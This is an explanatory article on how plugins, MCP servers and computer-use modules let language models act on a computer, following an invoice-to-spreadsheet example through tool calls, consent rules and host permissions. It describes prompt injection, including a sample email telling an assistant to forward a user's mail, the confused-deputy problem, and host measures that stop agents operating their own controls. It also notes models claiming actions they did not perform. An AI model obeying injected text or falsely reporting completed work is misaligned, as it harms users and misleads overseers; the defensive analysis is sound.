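# How plugins give language models access to a computer, and who controls what they do

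## What is a tool extension, and what can a model do without one?

A tool extension is software that lets a language model act on other software, for example to search a mailbox, change a file, run a command or click a button on a screen. A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces mostly text. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Companies have offered extensions for them since 2023, under names such as plugins, connectors and apps. With the right ones, a chat program can work through a long task on a person's own computer.

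The extension does not alter the model. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explains that a language model can only emit text out of the box, and that another process must follow any instructions in that text. Models have become far more capable since then, but the arrangement is the same. *How tool use works*, a current guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request, and code belonging to the developer or to Anthropic carries it out.

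Suppose a user wants an assistant to find an invoice in their email and enter its total in a spreadsheet. A model without extensions cannot open the mailbox. It can explain how to search for the invoice, and it can pick out the total if the user pastes in the message, but the user then has to type the number into the cell. The model might also write "I have entered the total" when no cell has changed. Anthropic similarly says that summaries, translations and general-knowledge questions need no tool, but that sending an email, updating a record or looking up today's prices does.

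### The tool call

With a mail extension, the model can answer the user's request with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as `{"name": "search_mail", "arguments": {"query": "invoice March"}}`. The model outputs a tool call just as it outputs prose, and nothing happens until other software executes it.

The model can produce such a message because its input already includes a description of the tool. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the developer's application sends a list of tools along with the user's request, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. OpenAI then inserts the list into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, in a syntax the model was trained on. Anthropic notes that the model never receives the tool's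 code, only the schema and whatever result comes back.

After the application runs the call, it sends the conversation to the model again with the result added. The model then produces either another call or a final answer. The invoice task needs at least three calls (search the mail, read the message, write the cell), and the application can refuse any of them.

Whether a developer can stop a tool call depends on who runs the code. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and some code execution on its own servers, and the call has usually finished before the developer's application receives notice of it. The developer can switch such a tool on or off in advance but usually can't stop an individual search. Software separate from the model still executes the call, but that software belongs to the company that supplies the model.

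### Who takes part

Six parties are involved in the invoice task. The user sets the task and owns the mailbox and the spreadsheet. The model produces the tool calls. The host is the application that runs the model in a loop, shows it tools and decides whether its requests go ahead. Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, are hosts. (A model and its host working together over many steps make up an agent.) The extension is any add-on that gives the host new tools, and a plugin is an extension in an installable package. The extension's author writes both its code and the description that enters the model's input. This description matters more than documentation usually does because, as *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out, the model takes it as trusted context. The operating system, such as macOS or Windows, controls what files and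 devices each program can reach.

Most of the formal responsibility falls on the host. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting hosts to extensions, and its architecture document makes the host responsible for security policy, consent and the user's authorisation decisions. The full conversation also stays with the host. An MCP server, the program that offers tools over MCP and carries out the calls, should receive only the context it needs, so a mail server would get the words to search for but not the budget. The document sets these duties for the people who write hosts and servers, but it doesn't show how well any particular host performs them.

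The task also contains six decisions, which different parties can make.

| Decision | In the invoice task | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools does the model have? | Mail search and spreadsheet editing, perhaps also sending mail | The user and the host, by what they install and enable |
| Which tool does it call? | Search first, then read, then write | The model |
| With what arguments? | The search words, the cell, the number | The model, within limits from the extension's author |
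| Does the call run? | Reading may go ahead at once; writing may need a yes | The host, by a stored rule, a question to the user or a second model |
| With whose authority? | The mail extension logs in as the user | The user, through earlier grants, and the operating system |
| What does the model learn afterwards? | The text of the message; a note that the cell has changed | The extension, by way of the host |

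The entries in the third column can change a good deal. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already has. A refund tool, for instance, can omit the order number field because the application's own code supplies the number. Similarly, an author could offer a spreadsheet tool that writes only to one column of one file, so the model could not direct it to a different file. Other features let the model decide more. Some OpenAI models can search a large catalogue of tools and load the ones that fit, which gives the model part of the first decision as well as the second.

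Authority is easy to overlook because the user settles it early, often on the day of installation. The invoice task needs one message, but a mail extension with the user's login can typically read all of the user's mail. In the last row, the model's only information about the spreadsheet is the result the extension returns, so if the extension reports success after a failed write, the model's final answer will probably repeat the error.

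### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The sender of the invoice, who isn't in the table, can also put text into the model's input. Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or tool result that leads the model to follow someone other than its user. For example, an email with an invoice might also tell any AI assistant to forward the user's other mail to the sender.

Prompt injection works because the user's request, the tool descriptions and the email all reach the model as text, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared it with SQL injection, an older attack in which words typed into a web form end up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, but the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that language models offer no such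 separation. Developers can try to detect attacks, mark some of the input as data, or train the model to rank instructions above data, but in the agency's view these measures all try to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks. The agency warns, in a passage quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Its argument is about whether attacks can be ruled out, not how often they succeed against a given model with given defences.

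A successful injection would do little harm if the agent had no access to anything of value. An agent with such access can become a confused deputy, which is a program with legitimate authority that is led by someone without that authority into using it for them. For example, an agent with access to a user's whole mailbox is a confused deputy if it sends the user's bank letters to a stranger because the stranger's email asked for them.

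The term "confused deputy" is much older than language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, took it from what he called a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy recounts that users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. As a UT Austin lecture, *Confused Deputy*, explains, the compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not change. A user could therefore make the compiler overwrite the bills by naming the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission to write to that file, which it did.

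The compiler was not deceived; it did what the user typed. A bug-free compiler would have done the same, because it held permissions from two sources and nothing tied a particular write to the person who wanted it. An agent has the same problem and is also worse at telling who is asking, since it can mistake a stranger's sentence for the user's. The NCSC therefore suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* summarizes the practical advice as designing systems that limit what compromised output can do.

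### From chat plugins to desktop control

OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins on 23 March 2023. A dozen companies, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier, had made the first ones. Each plugin had a manifest, a small file with one description for people and another for the model, and users chose which plugins to enable when they started a conversation. The plugins called services on their makers' servers and did not operate the user's machine. Of OpenAI's own two plugins, the web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the code interpreter ran Python without internet access. OpenAI reported that its red teamers, who attacked the system before release to test it, had found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent email.

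Function calling followed on 13 June 2023 and opened the method to outside developers. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced models trained further to recognise when a function would help and to produce its arguments as JSON, a standard form of structured text. "Your code executes the function", the programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that day, and passes the results back. Any company's application could now be a host. OpenAI also warned that a proof of concept had shown how instructions in untrusted tool output could lead a model to take unintended actions. It recommended using information only from trusted tools and asking the user before an application sends an email, posts online or buys something. The first recommendation is hard to follow in the invoice task, because anybody can send an email.

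Both of these releases depended on someone having built a tool for the job. Anthropic's computer use, in public beta from 22 October 2024, needed only a screen. The model received screenshots and produced mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, so it could in principle operate any program made for people. It was not yet good at this. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that the model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, when it worked from screenshots alone, and 22.0% when it could take more steps. The next-best system in the screenshot category scored 7.8%. Developers had to provide the computer themselves, as Willison (2024) notes in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, so they also chose what else was on it.

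Anthropic released MCP five weeks later, on 25 November 2024. Until then, according to its *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), every new data source needed its own custom connection. With MCP, a developer could write one server and use it with any compatible host. Anthropic published ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other services, and its desktop application could run servers, and therefore the extension's code, on the user's own computer. The protocol is now the usual way to connect agents to other software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads of the protocol's development kits a month in July 2026, four times the level at the start of the year, and more than 950 servers in Claude's own directory, with millions of daily users. Download counts include automated systems that fetch the same library repeatedly,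 so they are a better measure of growth than of how many people use MCP.

Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins* then introduced plugins, which are bundles that install with one command. They launched no later than October 2025, according to *Claude Code Plugins*, a note by the GitHub user rbstp (2025). Codex got plugins on 26 March 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches Codex plugins to streamline developer workflows*. Plugins can hold more than tools. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* lists MCP servers, hooks and skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. A hook is a command that the host runs at a set point in its work, so a plugin with hooks can run code on the machine without a tool call from the model.

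The same packages now include desktop control. In April 2026, a new version of Codex could operate a computer in the background while its owner used it for something else, according to Ars Technica's *New Codex features include the ability to use your computer* (2026). OpenAI's *Plugins* page now features Computer Use, for controlling Mac applications from ChatGPT, alongside plugins for spreadsheets and presentations. A user with the invoice task could therefore give the agent mail and spreadsheet tools, or let it click through the mail and spreadsheet programs on the screen.

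On 6 August 2026, maintainers from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel presented Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format that lets one package work in several hosts. Google joined them the same day. Kirschner (2026) explains in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* that the format leaves permissions, approval and sandboxing (confining a program to a restricted part of the machine) to each host. Writing for Google, Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) defend this choice in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, arguing that the provider of a code editor has different responsibilities to its users than the provider of a managed company platform. That is a fair reason, but it means that a plugin can be moved to another host without the limits on its tools. The same invoice plugin could need the user's approval for every change to the spreadsheet in one host and for none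 in another.

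## What happens between the model's request and the action?

Hosts can treat the same plugin differently because each host decides what to do with a call before the plugin receives it. The MCP specification is public, so a reader can follow a call to an extension that uses MCP from the model's output to the changed cell. The current version of the specification is dated 28 July 2026. The maintainers had aimed for another release in December, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of 16 November lists the next one for 30 March 2027.

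A host creates a separate client for each Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. The client is the part of the host that exchanges messages with that server, so whoever writes the host is responsible for the duties the specification assigns to "clients". For the invoice task, a host might have one client for a mail server on the internet and another for a spreadsheet server running on the user's own machine. The MCP maintainers wanted servers to be "extremely easy to build", so they left the complicated coordination, and with it most of the decisions, to the host.

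### The tool list

The first step can take place before the user has typed anything. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of each tool it offers. A spreadsheet server might return this one:

```json
{
  "name": "write_cell",
  "description": "Write a number to one cell of an open workbook",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
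      "workbook": { "type": "string" },
      "cell": { "type": "string" },
      "value": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["workbook", "cell", "value"]
  }
}
```

The server's author wrote all of this, but the host decides how much of the list goes into the model's context and in what form. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can pick and call one without the user naming it, but the page allows hosts to use other arrangements. A host could, for instance, keep `write_cell` out of the model's input until the user turns on editing.

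The server may also shorten the list to the tools that the user's login covers. If the login only allows reading mail, the server can leave out `send_mail`, and if the model calls it anyway, the server should return an "unknown tool" error.

Every tool that the host shows the model takes up room in the model's input. In an August roadmap post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers write that a hundred-tool server's whole list takes up this room before the user has asked a question, and that the model's choice of tool tends to get worse as the list grows, though they give no measurements. They plan to work on "progressive discovery", in which a server offers a small entry point and reveals more of its catalogue as the conversation narrows. The server would then have some influence over which tools the model sees at a given moment, which the host now decides.

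Hosts also have to distinguish between tools from different servers. The mail server and the spreadsheet server might both offer a tool named `search`, and the specification doesn't prevent this. It recommends that hosts add a prefix to each tool's name, but not one based on the name a server gives itself, because two servers can choose the same name.

### From the model's output to the server

MCP covers the messages between clients and servers, but not the step in which the model receives the tool definitions and emits a tool call. The format of the model's output depends on the company that supplies the model, so the host has to translate between that format and MCP messages.

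Suppose the model has found the email, read the total of 418.60 and produced a call to put that number in cell C14. The host can now run the call, refuse it or ask the user. If it goes ahead, its client sends this message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "write_cell",
    "arguments": { "workbook": "wb_5d2e", "cell": "C14", "value": 418.60 },
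    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "example-host", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": { "form": {} } }
    }
  }
}
```

The model chose the tool and the three arguments, taking the workbook value from an earlier call that opened the file. The client added the rest, including the protocol version, the name of the host's software and the client's capabilities, in this case that it can show the user a form. A server must reject a request that lacks either the version or the capabilities. The Model Context Protocol doesn't verify the software's name, and its maintainers advise against relying on that name for security decisions.

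This message doesn't record whether anybody approved the call, so the spreadsheet server would receive the same text whether or not the host had asked the user. This may change, as the Model Context Protocol roadmap mentions "human-presence attestation", a way to distinguish interactive clients from agents running unattended, as a possible topic for a new working group.

If the server is remote, a company can also block the call at its network gateway. Since July, a client that calls a server over HTTP, the protocol of the web, must repeat the method and the tool's name in the message's headers, which the gateway can read without opening the body. The company could therefore block `send_mail` for all its staff, even if their hosts allow it. The tool's name doesn't show who would receive the email, but the server's author can mark particular arguments to be copied into the headers too. The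 specification advises against doing this for passwords and personal data, because any intermediary on the network could then read them.

### What the server does with the call

What the call really does is up to the server. The schema says that `value` must be a number, but it cannot make the server write that number to C14, or stop it from doing something else as well. The Model Context Protocol overview warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution", so a faulty or dishonest server can do anything its own permissions allow. Servers must validate their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. A host has no direct view of whether they do. It sees only what comes back:

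```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Wrote 418.60 to C14" }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host adds this text to the conversation and runs the model again. If the workbook had been locked, a correctly written server would have set `isError` to true and given the reason. Hosts should pass such errors to the model, which can then correct its arguments and try again. Hosts may also pass on errors caused by malformed requests, such as one with a misspelled tool name, but the maintainers expect models to recover from those less often.

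A server can return the same output as both text and structured data. According to the August roadmap post, the server's developer cannot know which version a host will show the model. A tool's author can publish a schema for the structured output, and hosts should validate results against it, but if the host then shows the model the text, the check does not cover what the model reads.

Even a check on the right version covers only the format of the data. An email body is a valid string whether it contains an invoice or instructions for an AI assistant, so a message containing a prompt injection can pass every format check.

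Under the protocol's design, no server should be able to "see into" another. In the invoice task, the spreadsheet server receives a workbook, a cell and a number, but not the email. However, the model reads the results from both servers and writes the arguments for both. The task depends on this, because the model has to pass the total from the mail server to the spreadsheet server, and it could pass on a paragraph from a bank letter in the same way. The isolation between servers is therefore only as good as the host's control over the arguments. The specification recommends showing the user a call's inputs before sending it, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration".

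### What the specification requires and what it recommends

MCP uses capitalised key words common in internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences. The Model Context Protocol overview states that these words have their special meaning only in capitals, which matters for consent.

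| Provision | Wording | Who has to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| A person is able to deny tool calls | SHOULD | Host |
| The user sees a call's arguments before it goes out | SHOULD | Host |
| Annotations on tools count as untrusted, unless the server is trusted | MUST | Host |
| The server validates inputs, controls access, limits the rate of calls and sanitises outputs | MUST | Server |
| The user gives explicit consent before any tool runs | "must", in lower case | Host |
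| The user can decline or cancel when a server asks a question | MUST | Host |

According to the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools page, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny calls. The overview's wording is stricter: "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But that "must" is in lower case, so by the overview's own rule it isn't a formal requirement. A host that runs every call without asking anyone can therefore still conform to MCP if its developers had a good reason to depart from the "SHOULD" recommendation. The overview's sentence is still hard to read as optional in ordinary English, so developers who skip consent go against the protocol's stated principles, though they don't break a binding rule.

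The two pages also differ on how much needs approval. The overview doesn't specify whether consent before "any tool" means asking the user at every call or only once, when they connect the server. A stored allow rule in the host could therefore reasonably count as advance consent. The tools page recommends confirmation prompts for "operations" in one place and for "sensitive operations" in another, without defining "sensitive". Many developers would not count reading an email as sensitive, but in the invoice task that step puts a stranger's text into the model's input. Whether prompts work in practice depends on the people who answer them.

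The rule about annotations is firmer. Annotations are optional labels that describe a tool's behaviour, for example that it only reads data. Hosts must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because the server's author writes them and a host might otherwise skip the prompt for a tool falsely labelled as read-only. The tools page doesn't explain what makes a server trusted. A server reports its own name, so the host needs some outside basis for trust, such as a list of servers that the host's maker has reviewed.

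No equally firm rule covers a tool's description. The overview states only, again in lower case, that descriptions of tool behaviour "should be considered untrusted". A host can ignore a label when deciding whether to prompt, but a model needs some description to use the tool, and misleading descriptions are one way an extension can affect a model.

Immediately after these principles, the overview says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". If a client leaves out the protocol version, the server rejects the request. But the server can't detect that a host has failed to ask its user for consent, because that exchange isn't recorded in the message. Likewise, the host can't detect that a server has failed to sanitise its output. Each side has to rely on the other's developers to follow the requirements, even where those are written with capitalised words such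 as "MUST".

The July revision did not change this part. The November 2025 overview (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already contained the same principles, and the tools page from that date (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already stated that a human SHOULD be in the loop.

### State handles in place of sessions

The revision changed how a server keeps track of work that takes several calls. Under the old rules, the client and server had to begin with a handshake, after which the server could open a session and store information about that client. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, notes that the protocol left the use of sessions up to each developer.

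That ambiguity caused trouble because developers could make mistaken assumptions about sessions. According to the foundation, such a mistake could lead two conversations to share state through one server, so that instructions from one influenced the other. For example, a spreadsheet server that remembered "the current workbook" could write one conversation's invoice total into a file that another had just opened.

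The maintainers have now removed the handshake and the session, mainly because developers of large remote servers had asked for better reliability and an easier way to spread traffic over many machines. Each request now carries all the information a server needs to process it, so any copy of the server can answer. A server may still need to connect one call with the next, and *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed that the server create an identifier for the model to include in later calls.

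The value `wb_5d2e` in the invoice message is such a handle. The model first calls a tool that opens the workbook, and the server returns the handle in an ordinary result. The model then copies it into the arguments of `write_cell`. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) report in the release announcement that handles work better than hidden session state because the model can see them and pass them between tools. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that handles make state visible to auditors, who can see in the log which workbook each call was for.

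The model can also copy the wrong handle. If the user has two workbooks open and is allowed to edit both, the server will accept either handle and write to the wrong workbook. A permission prompt might not help, since few people could tell from `wb_5d2e` which file they were about to change. The mistake would be much easier to catch if the host or server displayed the file's title.

According to the tools page, a server with a login should treat a handle as "a name, not a capability". The server should check the caller's authorisation on every call, so that knowing the handle is not enough to use the workbook. On a server without a login, anyone who has the handle can use it, so it should be hard to guess and expire. The server's author should also put the handle's lifetime in the description of the tool that creates it, where the model can see it.

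None of this guidance is a binding part of the specification. Before the release, the network and security company Akamai argued that the new design prevents the hijacking of protocol sessions but leaves developers to build critical security boundaries themselves. Akamai has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells products that build such boundaries, but the advice on handles is not binding, which supports the argument.

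### When the server needs an answer

Sometimes a server can't finish a call without more information. Before July, it could send its own request while the call was still open. Through these requests, a server could ask the user a question, use the host's model, or ask which file locations the host had exposed or recommended (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification now forbids servers from initiating requests, so the server returns an unfinished result instead.

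Suppose C14 already contains a number. The spreadsheet server could answer the call like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "overwrite": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "C14 already contains 395.00. Replace it?",
          "requestedSchema": {
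            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "replace": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["replace"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "(protected text)"
  }
}
```

At this point the first call is over. The host shows the question to the user, and its client sends the original `tools/call` again with a new `id`, the answer and an exact copy of `requestState`. The server can then write the cell, or request more input if something is missing. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) forbids servers to assume that a client will answer or retry, so the host can end the exchange by not responding.

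The `requestState` field lets the server resume its work without storing anything in the meantime. Because the field's text passes through the client, someone could alter it, so the server must treat it as if an attacker controlled it. If the text affects what the server will do or whom it will let in, the server must protect it cryptographically and reject any version that fails the check. The server should also tie the text to one user and one request and make it expire soon. Even then, a client could send the same text twice before it expires, so a server that handles something like a one-time payment has to keep its own record of what it has already done.

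In MCP, a server's question to the user is called elicitation, and the rules for it are stricter than those for tool calls. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires a host that supports such questions to make clear which server is asking, offer clear ways to decline and to cancel, and let the user review and change a form before it is sent. For tool calls, the protocol only recommends giving the user a way to refuse. Some of this difference is reasonable because an agent may make hundreds of calls in an afternoon and a server's questions are presumably rarer, but a call can do far more damage than a form.

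Servers may not use forms to request passwords, payment details or other secrets. They must instead send the user to a web page, and the host must show the page's domain and get the user's consent before opening it. The secret then goes directly from the user to the server's page without passing through the host or the model. Here, an "accept" from the host means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server must check separately whether the user finished there.

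Questions from the server can be a useful second check. In a comment published with the Model Context Protocol release, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says it plans to have its tools confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before they act. The server often has information about a call's effects that the host lacks, such as the fact that C14 is already full in the invoice example. But the server's author decides whether to ask and writes the wording, and a dishonest author would leave the question out. The server also can't verify that a person pressed the button, because the answer comes from the client. The host's own approval step is therefore still necessary.

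The July release also includes MCP Apps, an official extension of the protocol that lets a server supply a small interactive page, such as a form with a save button. The host displays the page in a restricted frame. Actions from the page, such as a click on that button, go through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the release candidate.

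### Sampling and Roots

The maintainers have deprecated the other two kinds of request. Both still work, and servers can make them through unfinished results, but new software should not adopt them. They will stay in the specification for at least twelve months from the July release, so they should still be in the version due in March 2027.

Sampling let a server use the host's model. The mail server, for example, could have asked for a summary of a long message without having its own model. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, explains that few clients supported sampling, partly because a proper version needed human approval, a way to select a model and substantial security work. Van Gent also considers it the most security-sensitive of the deprecated features because it gave attackers a way to inject prompts and steal data.

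The suggested replacement is for servers to call a model supplier directly. This closes the path through the host, but it has a drawback that Van Gent's security assessment omits. With Sampling, the server's prompt passed through the host, which could show it to the user or refuse it. If a mail server sends messages to a model supplier on its own account, the host can't see the request, and the user may never learn which company's model processed the mail.

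A host could use a feature called roots to send a server a list of folders relevant to the work, such as the user's folder of accounts. The name suggested more protection than the feature gave. The current Model Context Protocol page calls these lists "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism". Servers SHOULD respect them, but the protocol doesn't enforce this. A user who chose one folder in a menu could easily have believed that the spreadsheet server had no access to the others.

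Van Gent argues for dropping Roots because its meaning is vague, its adoption is low, and removing it stops hosts from revealing details of the user's file system to servers. Developers can instead put file locations in the server's configuration or pass them as arguments to a tool. The user or an administrator typically writes the configuration, but the model usually fills in the arguments, so a spreadsheet server that accepts any path as an argument lets the model decide which file to open. Neither option restricts a server that ignores the locations it receives. If the spreadsheet server runs on the user's machine, the operating system or a sandbox around the server determines which files it can open.

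## How does a plugin let a model see the screen and use the mouse?

A spreadsheet server can write to a cell because its author built a tool for that, but many programs have no such server. To operate those programs, a host can use a computer-use module, which sends the model a screenshot, carries out the click or keystroke the model requests, and sends a new screenshot.

### From a screenshot to a click

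Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documents this loop for developers who build their own hosts. It describes 17 tools that a developer adds to a request with a single entry. Three report on the screen: `screenshot` captures all of it, `zoom` captures one region at full resolution, and `cursor_position` gives the location of the pointer. Ten operate the mouse, three operate the keyboard, and `wait` pauses while a program loads. None of the 17 tools has a field for the name of a program, file or cell. The developer's application runs every call the model makes.

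Suppose the agent has read the total of 418.60 in the email and the spreadsheet is now open on the screen. The application sends the model a screenshot, and the model responds with four calls at once:

```json
[
  { "type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_01", "toolset_name": "computer",
    "name": "left_click", "input": { "coordinate": [412, 530] } },
  { "type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_02", "toolset_name": "computer",
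    "name": "type", "input": { "text": "418.60" } },
  { "type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_03", "toolset_name": "computer",
    "name": "key", "input": { "text": "Return" } },
  { "type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_04", "toolset_name": "computer",
    "name": "screenshot", "input": {} }
]
```

The application runs these in order. Before it clicks, it has to convert the coordinates, which are measured in screenshot pixels from the top left corner. The screenshot is often smaller than the screen. Claude Code, for instance, shrinks a capture of a 16-inch MacBook Pro display from 3456 by 2234 pixels to roughly 1372 by 887, according to Anthropic's command-line guide, *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. An application that did the same would multiply both coordinates by about 2.52, which puts the click at (1038, 1335) on the real display. macOS measures mouse positions in points, which are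 normally two pixels wide on this display, so the final position is about (519, 667).

The application then has the operating system create two input events at that position, one for pressing the left button and one for releasing it. The operating system passes them to the window under that point, and the spreadsheet program selects the cell there, much as it would if the user had clicked. If the model chose a position one row too low, the program selects C15.

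The application returns `OK` to the model either way. The `OK` means only that the application performed the click, whereas the spreadsheet server's result, "Wrote 418.60 to C14", at least named the cell. The next two calls enter the number in whichever cell is selected, and the model doesn't receive a screenshot until after the fourth call. A spreadsheet server could also ask for confirmation before replacing the 395.00 already in C14. The spreadsheet program would normally replace it without asking, as it does when anyone types over a number.

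If an action fails, the application should skip the remaining calls and tell the model which ones it didn't execute. A click in the wrong place doesn't count as a failure, so the model has to spot the mistake in the next screenshot. Anthropic warns that Claude "sometimes assumes outcomes of its actions" without checking them, and suggests that developers tell it to take a screenshot after each step and evaluate the result.

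One response can contain several calls that together complete an action, so Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each call. But a person who sees only "left click at (412, 530)" can't tell whether the click will land on a cell or a Delete button. To be useful, the confirmation request would also have to show the screenshot or say what is at that position.

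The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the application ends it. Anthropic's sample code stops after ten rounds by default. The equivalent tool in OpenAI's programming interface works in nearly the same way. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes how the developer's software runs a list of actions in order and returns a new screenshot.

Every screenshot also shows the model whatever text is on the screen, including text written by strangers. Anthropic acknowledges that instructions on a web page or inside an image might override the user's. It has trained the model to resist such instructions and runs classifiers on the screenshots. If the classifiers flag a suspicious instruction, they prompt the model to check whether it came from the user.

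### Pixels and the accessibility tree

Screenshots work for every program that displays anything, but the model has to interpret the image. A module can get more exact information from the accessibility tree, a structured description of a window's contents that programs provide mainly for screen readers and similar aids. The tree lists buttons, text fields and other elements, typically with their type, label and current value. For example, it might list a cell labelled C14 with the value 395.00. The module can often also have the program press a button or change a field directly, without anyone calculating coordinates.

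This also makes an action easier to check. A host can recognise a request to press a button labelled "Send", and a person can judge it, but neither can interpret a click at a pair of coordinates without the picture. However, a label is only as reliable as its author, and in a browser much of the tree comes from the web page, so a stranger may have written the labels.

The tree's main weakness is that it depends on each program's developers. If a program draws its own controls and doesn't describe them, the tree may contain one blank area where the user sees a full grid. Such gaps can also affect privacy. OpenWork, a smaller host with its own computer-use module, leaves out and masks standard password fields when the app marks them correctly, but its documentation warns that custom controls may not be marked this way. The tree can also include text that isn't currently visible, such as rows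 the user has scrolled past, so the model may receive more than a screenshot would show.

Companies use both methods. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes Appshots, a feature that attaches a Mac window to a chat as a screenshot, with any text the app makes available. For tasks that stay inside web pages, Anthropic recommends a separate browser tool, which reads and acts on the page itself. On macOS, the Accessibility permission lets an application read other programs' trees and control those programs, so the user can't tell from the permission's name which method a module relies on.

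### Claude's module and the Codex plugin

In its developer guide, Anthropic states that computer use "requires a sandboxed computing environment" and recommends a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges. Its example system runs on a virtual display inside such a container. The modules that Anthropic and OpenAI ship to ordinary users run on the user's own desktop instead. This makes them useful for the invoice task because the user's mail program and spreadsheet are already there and the user is logged in.

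In Claude Code, the module is a built-in MCP server named `computer-use`. It is off by default, and the user enables it for each project. The user must also grant two macOS permissions, Screen Recording so that Claude can see the screen and Accessibility so that it can click, type and scroll. The first time Claude needs a particular app in a session, the host asks the user for approval. According to Anthropic, this prompt shows the apps involved, any extra access such as the clipboard, and how many other apps the host will hide while Claude works. The approval lasts until the session ends.

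Approving an app doesn't always give the model full control of it. The host assigns each app to one of three tiers according to its category, and the user can't change the tier. According to Anthropic's documentation for the Claude desktop app, browsers and trading platforms are view-only, so Claude can see them in screenshots but not operate them. In terminals and code editors, Claude can click and scroll but not type. It has full control of all other approved apps, including the user's mail and spreadsheet programs. If the user reads mail in a browser, Claude could use this module to see an invoice that was already open, but not to open the message.

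OpenAI's Codex plugin needs the same two macOS permissions. Its guide, *Computer Use*, distinguishes three kinds of control. The macOS permissions let Codex see and operate apps at all, and app approvals determine which ones it may use. File changes and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) follow the conversation's sandbox and approval settings. Restricting shell commands therefore does not restrict what Codex can do by clicking in an approved app.

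| | Claude's module | Codex plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Saved app approvals | None; approvals end with the session | Yes, if the user chooses "Always allow" |
| Browsers | View only | Codex can operate a browser the user has approved |
| Terminals | Click only, with a warning | Codex can't operate them |
| Extra questions | Warnings for apps with broad reach | Codex may ask before sensitive or disruptive actions |
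| Company use | Not on Team or Enterprise plans | Administrators can allow or block individual apps |

The Codex plugin and Claude's module handle browsers very differently. The Codex plugin lets the agent work on pages where the user is already signed in, and OpenAI cautions that websites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as the user's own. The tiers in Claude's module prevent this kind of direct control, but Claude can still operate a browser through a separate extension, so the tiers mainly affect which tool it uses.

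Both companies also try to keep the agent away from its own controls. Codex can't operate its own windows, because that could let it bypass its security policies, and it can't log in as an administrator or approve macOS security prompts. Claude Code excludes its terminal window from screenshots, so the text of its prompts doesn't return to the model in an image. The user can press Esc anywhere to stop it, and the host intercepts that key press so an injected instruction can't use it to close a dialog.

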